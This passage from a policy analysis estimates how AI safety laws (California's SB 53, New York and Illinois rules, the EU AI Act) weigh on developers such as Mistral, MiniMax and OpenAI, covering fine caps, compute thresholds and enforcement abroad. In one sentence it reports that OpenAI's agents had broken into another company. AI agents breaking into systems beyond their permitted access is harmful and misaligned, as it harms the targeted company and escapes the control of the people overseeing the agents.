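None of the three company posts from August and early September gives a fine or a transparency law as a reason for slowing down. On its own, this is weak evidence that the laws had no effect, because a company under investigation has little to gain from saying it stopped training to avoid liability. Public statements can also lag behind events. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed a pause of several weeks in its riskier RL environments.

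SB 53 may have played some part in OpenAI's decision. The Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, so continuing without them could have broken California law. But a $1 million fine doesn't explain a delay worth tens of millions of dollars, and OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had just broken into another company, it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and customers and regulators were watching. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack.

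The timing also counts against fines as the cause. OpenAI's summer pause came before California announced its formal investigation in September, and Anthropic's April freeze came before incidents involving its own models became public. California had not brought an SB 53 case against anyone.

Competition limits how far voluntary restraint will go. Alongside the pretraining delay, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successor, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure on laboratories from investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in its stock-market debut less than two weeks earlier, which makes a delay easier to fund but also gives it more shareholders who might object.

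Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. According to UA.News, he wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before release, and to let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous. Unlike the current laws, such a rule could impose a cost that a lab couldn't avoid through disclosure alone. If the assessment delayed a flagship model by one month, the delay would cost OpenAI about $170 million on the assumptions used here, five times the high estimate for a year of compliance with the current laws.

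## Do the costs weigh more on smaller developers?

Compliance takes a larger share of a small developer's budget because much of the work is the same whatever the company earns. A company with half the revenue spends twice as large a share of it on that work. A cost that OpenAI could cover with a few hours of research spending might be a serious expense for a company with $80 million in sales.

The American states mostly avoid this problem by limiting their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU has no such revenue test, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same duties as Google.

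### Mistral and MiniMax

The French developer Mistral will probably soon cross the $500 million revenue threshold. Its annual run rate was above $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and the company aimed for $1 billion by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. The run rate is based on the previous month's sales, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, so January's sales were about $33 million. If sales grow by a steady percentage each month and reach $83 million in December, in line with the $1 billion target, revenue for 2026 will be about $660 million. The same method gives about $110 million for 2025.

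In January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a more optimistic forecast of over €1 billion ($1.2 billion) in 2026 revenue, according to Telecom Live's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). That would require average sales of $100 million a month, more than the December figure implied by the company's own target, so $660 million seems a safer estimate.

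On that estimate, Mistral will pass the revenue test in January 2027. The main state duties would then apply if it had also begun a training run above 10^26 FLOP. No published estimate appears to put a Mistral model above that threshold, but the company could afford such a run. The smallest would cost about $140 million, and Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September and plans to train "bigger and faster models".

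MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is much smaller. It reported 2025 revenue of about $79 million and research and development spending of about $253 million.

The table applies the earlier compliance estimates to both companies, with OpenAI for comparison. MiniMax has no figure in the last row because the audit and state fees apply only above $500 million.

| Annual compliance cost | MiniMax, 2025 revenue | Mistral, estimated 2026 revenue | OpenAI, 2025 revenue |
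|---|---|---|---|
| One model, $3.1 million | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Six models, $18 million | 23% | 2.7% | 0.14% |
| Six models plus audit and state fees, $34 million | n/a | 5.2% | 0.26% |

MiniMax's percentages of revenue overstate its burden, because it spends three times its revenue on research. Compliance for one model costs 1.2 percent of its research budget, and for six models 7 percent. A small company is also unlikely to release six models a year above the thresholds, and salaries in Paris and Shanghai are lower than the San Francisco salaries used in the estimates. Still, the burden on Mistral is about 20 times OpenAI's, and at 5 percent of revenue it would be a noticeable expense.

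The state fees could make the difference larger or smaller, depending on how New York and Illinois divide them among developers. If New York's office cost $20 million a year, the high case used earlier, and Mistral shared that cost equally with the five companies in the budget table, Mistral would pay $3.3 million. If the state divided the cost in proportion to revenue, Mistral would pay about $20,000, because Alphabet and Meta would cover almost everything. New York's regulator can therefore largely determine how heavily the costs weigh on a company just above the threshold when it writes its rules.

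### How the €15 million alternative works

The AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and this weighs most on small companies. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
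| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €250 million | €7.5 million | €15 million | 6% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |

At $1.20 to the euro, the rate in Telecom Live's report, Mistral's estimated 2025 revenue is about €92 million, and its maximum fine is 16 percent of that. MiniMax's maximum fine is 23 percent of its revenue. A start-up with no revenue could still face a fine of €15 million. With 2026 revenue of roughly €550 million, Mistral would be just past the level at which the maximum fine starts to rise with revenue, and its maximum would be €16.5 million.

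Elsewhere in the Act, maximum fines can be lower for small firms. Article 99 covers breaches of most of the Act's other rules, such as those for high-risk systems. Under this article, the maximum for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus extended this relief, for most fines under Article 99, to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

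Neither version helps a model developer, because the relief applies to "each fine referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99, while fines on model providers come under Article 101. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows no change to Article 101. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has no amendments between those to Article 99 and those to Article 111.

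Mistral had around 250 employees in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*, so it may well have been the right size for a small mid-cap. Based on that year's revenue, its maximum fine would be €2.8 million for a breach in the 3 percent band of Article 99. The maximum for a breach of the model rules is €15 million, more than five times as much.

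The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office power over many AI systems, such as chatbots, made by the same company as the underlying model. Fines on those systems follow Article 99, including its relief for small firms. A small company could therefore face the lower cap for a fault in its chatbot and the higher cap for a fault in the model that runs it.

The Commission must still keep fines proportionate, and it would struggle to justify taking a sixth of a start-up's revenue for a late document. If it imposed 5.5 percent of the maximum, the median in the earlier table of European fines, Mistral would pay about €825,000. The fines in that table fell on much larger companies, though, and a regulator might impose a larger share of a €15 million cap than of a €15 billion one.

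### Is it worth training a smaller model to avoid the rules?

A company can avoid some duties by keeping its training run just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which is the most direct way these laws could change model size. The company saves the compliance cost but loses whatever the extra compute would have added.

A simple model shows when that trade is worthwhile. Assume that each doubling of compute adds the same value, and that without the law the company would choose the size at which the next dollar of compute just pays for itself. Let K be the cost of a run exactly at the threshold, and r the planned size divided by the threshold. Stopping at the threshold then costs the company:

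net loss = K × (r ln r − r + 1)

The company should shrink the run if this loss is less than the compliance cost.

At the low rental price used earlier, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million. A company that planned to exceed the threshold by 10 percent would lose about $70,000 by stopping at it, because the extra compute would have been worth only slightly more than it cost. Compliance at this size would cost about $2.4 million, midway between The Future Society's estimates for 10^24 and 10^26 with prices doubled. The table shows the largest planned run that would be worth shrinking to the threshold.

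| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compliance cost avoided | Largest run worth shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | $14 million | $2.4 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (states), one model | $140 million | $3.1 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 (states), high estimate for a year | $140 million | $34 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The incentive exists, but only for a narrow range of plans. A company that wants to train with ten times the threshold has no reason to shrink its run, and laboratories often aim for several times their last run. The range also depends on K. A larger final run usually needs more experiments and staff. If those made the run ten times as expensive, the limit at the EU threshold would fall from 1.6 × 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^25. If compliance instead required ten extra staff at $1 million each, the limit would rise to 2.4 × 10^25.

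Companies can't always avoid these obligations by keeping a model below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. Under the state laws, a frontier developer is a company that "has trained" a model above 10^26 operations, so a company that has done this once would probably remain covered even if its next model were smaller. Staying below the threshold therefore saves money mainly for companies that have never exceeded it.

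For a company below $500 million in revenue, the 10^26 threshold hardly matters, since crossing it brings only the basic duties. Few companies would gain from holding their revenue below $500 million. If each dollar of sales yields 50 cents of profit, giving up $68 million of sales to save $34 million in compliance breaks even, so only companies with revenue between $500 million and $568 million would consider it. Mistral's estimated revenue grew by $550 million in a year, a pace that would carry it through that range in under two months. Investors also valued the company in September at more than €21 billion (Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*), about 38 times its estimated 2026 revenue, so giving up sales to avoid an audit would be costly for them.

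### Has any developer done it?

There is no public evidence that a developer has shrunk a training run to stay below a legal threshold. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, with about two new ones a month during 2024, the year the AI Act became law. In a projection that year, Epoch expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Neither the count nor the projection suggests that developers are limiting training runs to stay below the thresholds.

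However, counts of models above a threshold don't show how many stopped just short of it. A better test would be to look for a cluster of models slightly below 10^25 FLOP, but outsiders couldn't detect one reliably. Most developers don't publish their training compute, and Epoch's estimates for closed models can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would look the same as one trained with 1.2 × 10^25.

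Mistral should have had the strongest reason to hold back, as a small European company under the EU rules. Epoch estimated that Mistral Large 2, released eight days before the Act came into force on August 1, 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the Act's threshold. The company later signed the code of practice, and in October 2026 it released the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, according to Journal du Net's *Des revenus et des compétences* (2026).

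Journal du Net attributes Mistral's limits to a lack of money. Mistral raised about €5.8 billion between 2023 and September 2026, far less than its American rivals. Since the summer, it has also sold access to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Hosting another company's model avoids the cost of training one, but the article explains the choice mainly as a way to earn recurring revenue, not to avoid regulation.

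DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a leading model below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its V3 model used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP and, by the company's own account, about $5.6 million in chip time. Efficient engineering and limited access to advanced chips explain the low compute use better than European law does. Still, V3 shows that a company can build a competitive model without crossing the threshold, so avoiding it may be easier than EU lawmakers expected.

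### Developers in China and elsewhere

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes models supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity (Osborne Clarke). A Chinese company that publishes open weights for Europeans to download is therefore probably covered, although open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from some duties.

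California's law has no explicit territorial limit, and New York's requires a link to the state. For Chinese companies, the size tests matter more than these territorial rules. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025 and would easily count as a large developer if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, while MiniMax would be too small to count even then. In Epoch's 2025 estimates, no Chinese model was above that threshold. If Freshfields is right that the EU bases fines on the whole group's turnover, Alibaba's maximum fine there would be about $4.1 billion.

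Collecting a fine is harder than imposing one. The European Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine and another five to enforce it. Member states can collect it on the Commission's behalf, but they can seize property or payments only within their own territory. Courts generally don't enforce foreign fines, and a Chinese court is unlikely to make an exception.

Regulators can pursue TikTok under EU privacy law because it has offices, staff and advertising revenue in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photos, has no establishment in the EU. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024, and it has contested their jurisdiction instead of paying. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble TikTok because they have Irish subsidiaries and valuable European customers,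 while a developer that only posts weights online is more like Clearview.

The same applies in the United States. California could win a judgment against Alibaba and look for assets there, where the company's shares trade. A judgment against a company with no American property might be worth nothing.

Regulators can still block access. Under its July 2026 procedural rules, the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But regulators can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded, so those copies keep working.

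Responsibility can also move to a company that is easier to fine. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a business that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. A European company could then have to document a model it didn't train, and pay a fine if it couldn't.

A developer in Paris and one in Shanghai can therefore have the same revenue and legal duties but different expected costs. If Mistral committed a serious breach and had a 14 percent chance of paying the full €15 million, its expected fine would be about $2.5 million. A competitor with no European assets would have an expected fine close to zero, unless it wanted to keep selling in Europe.
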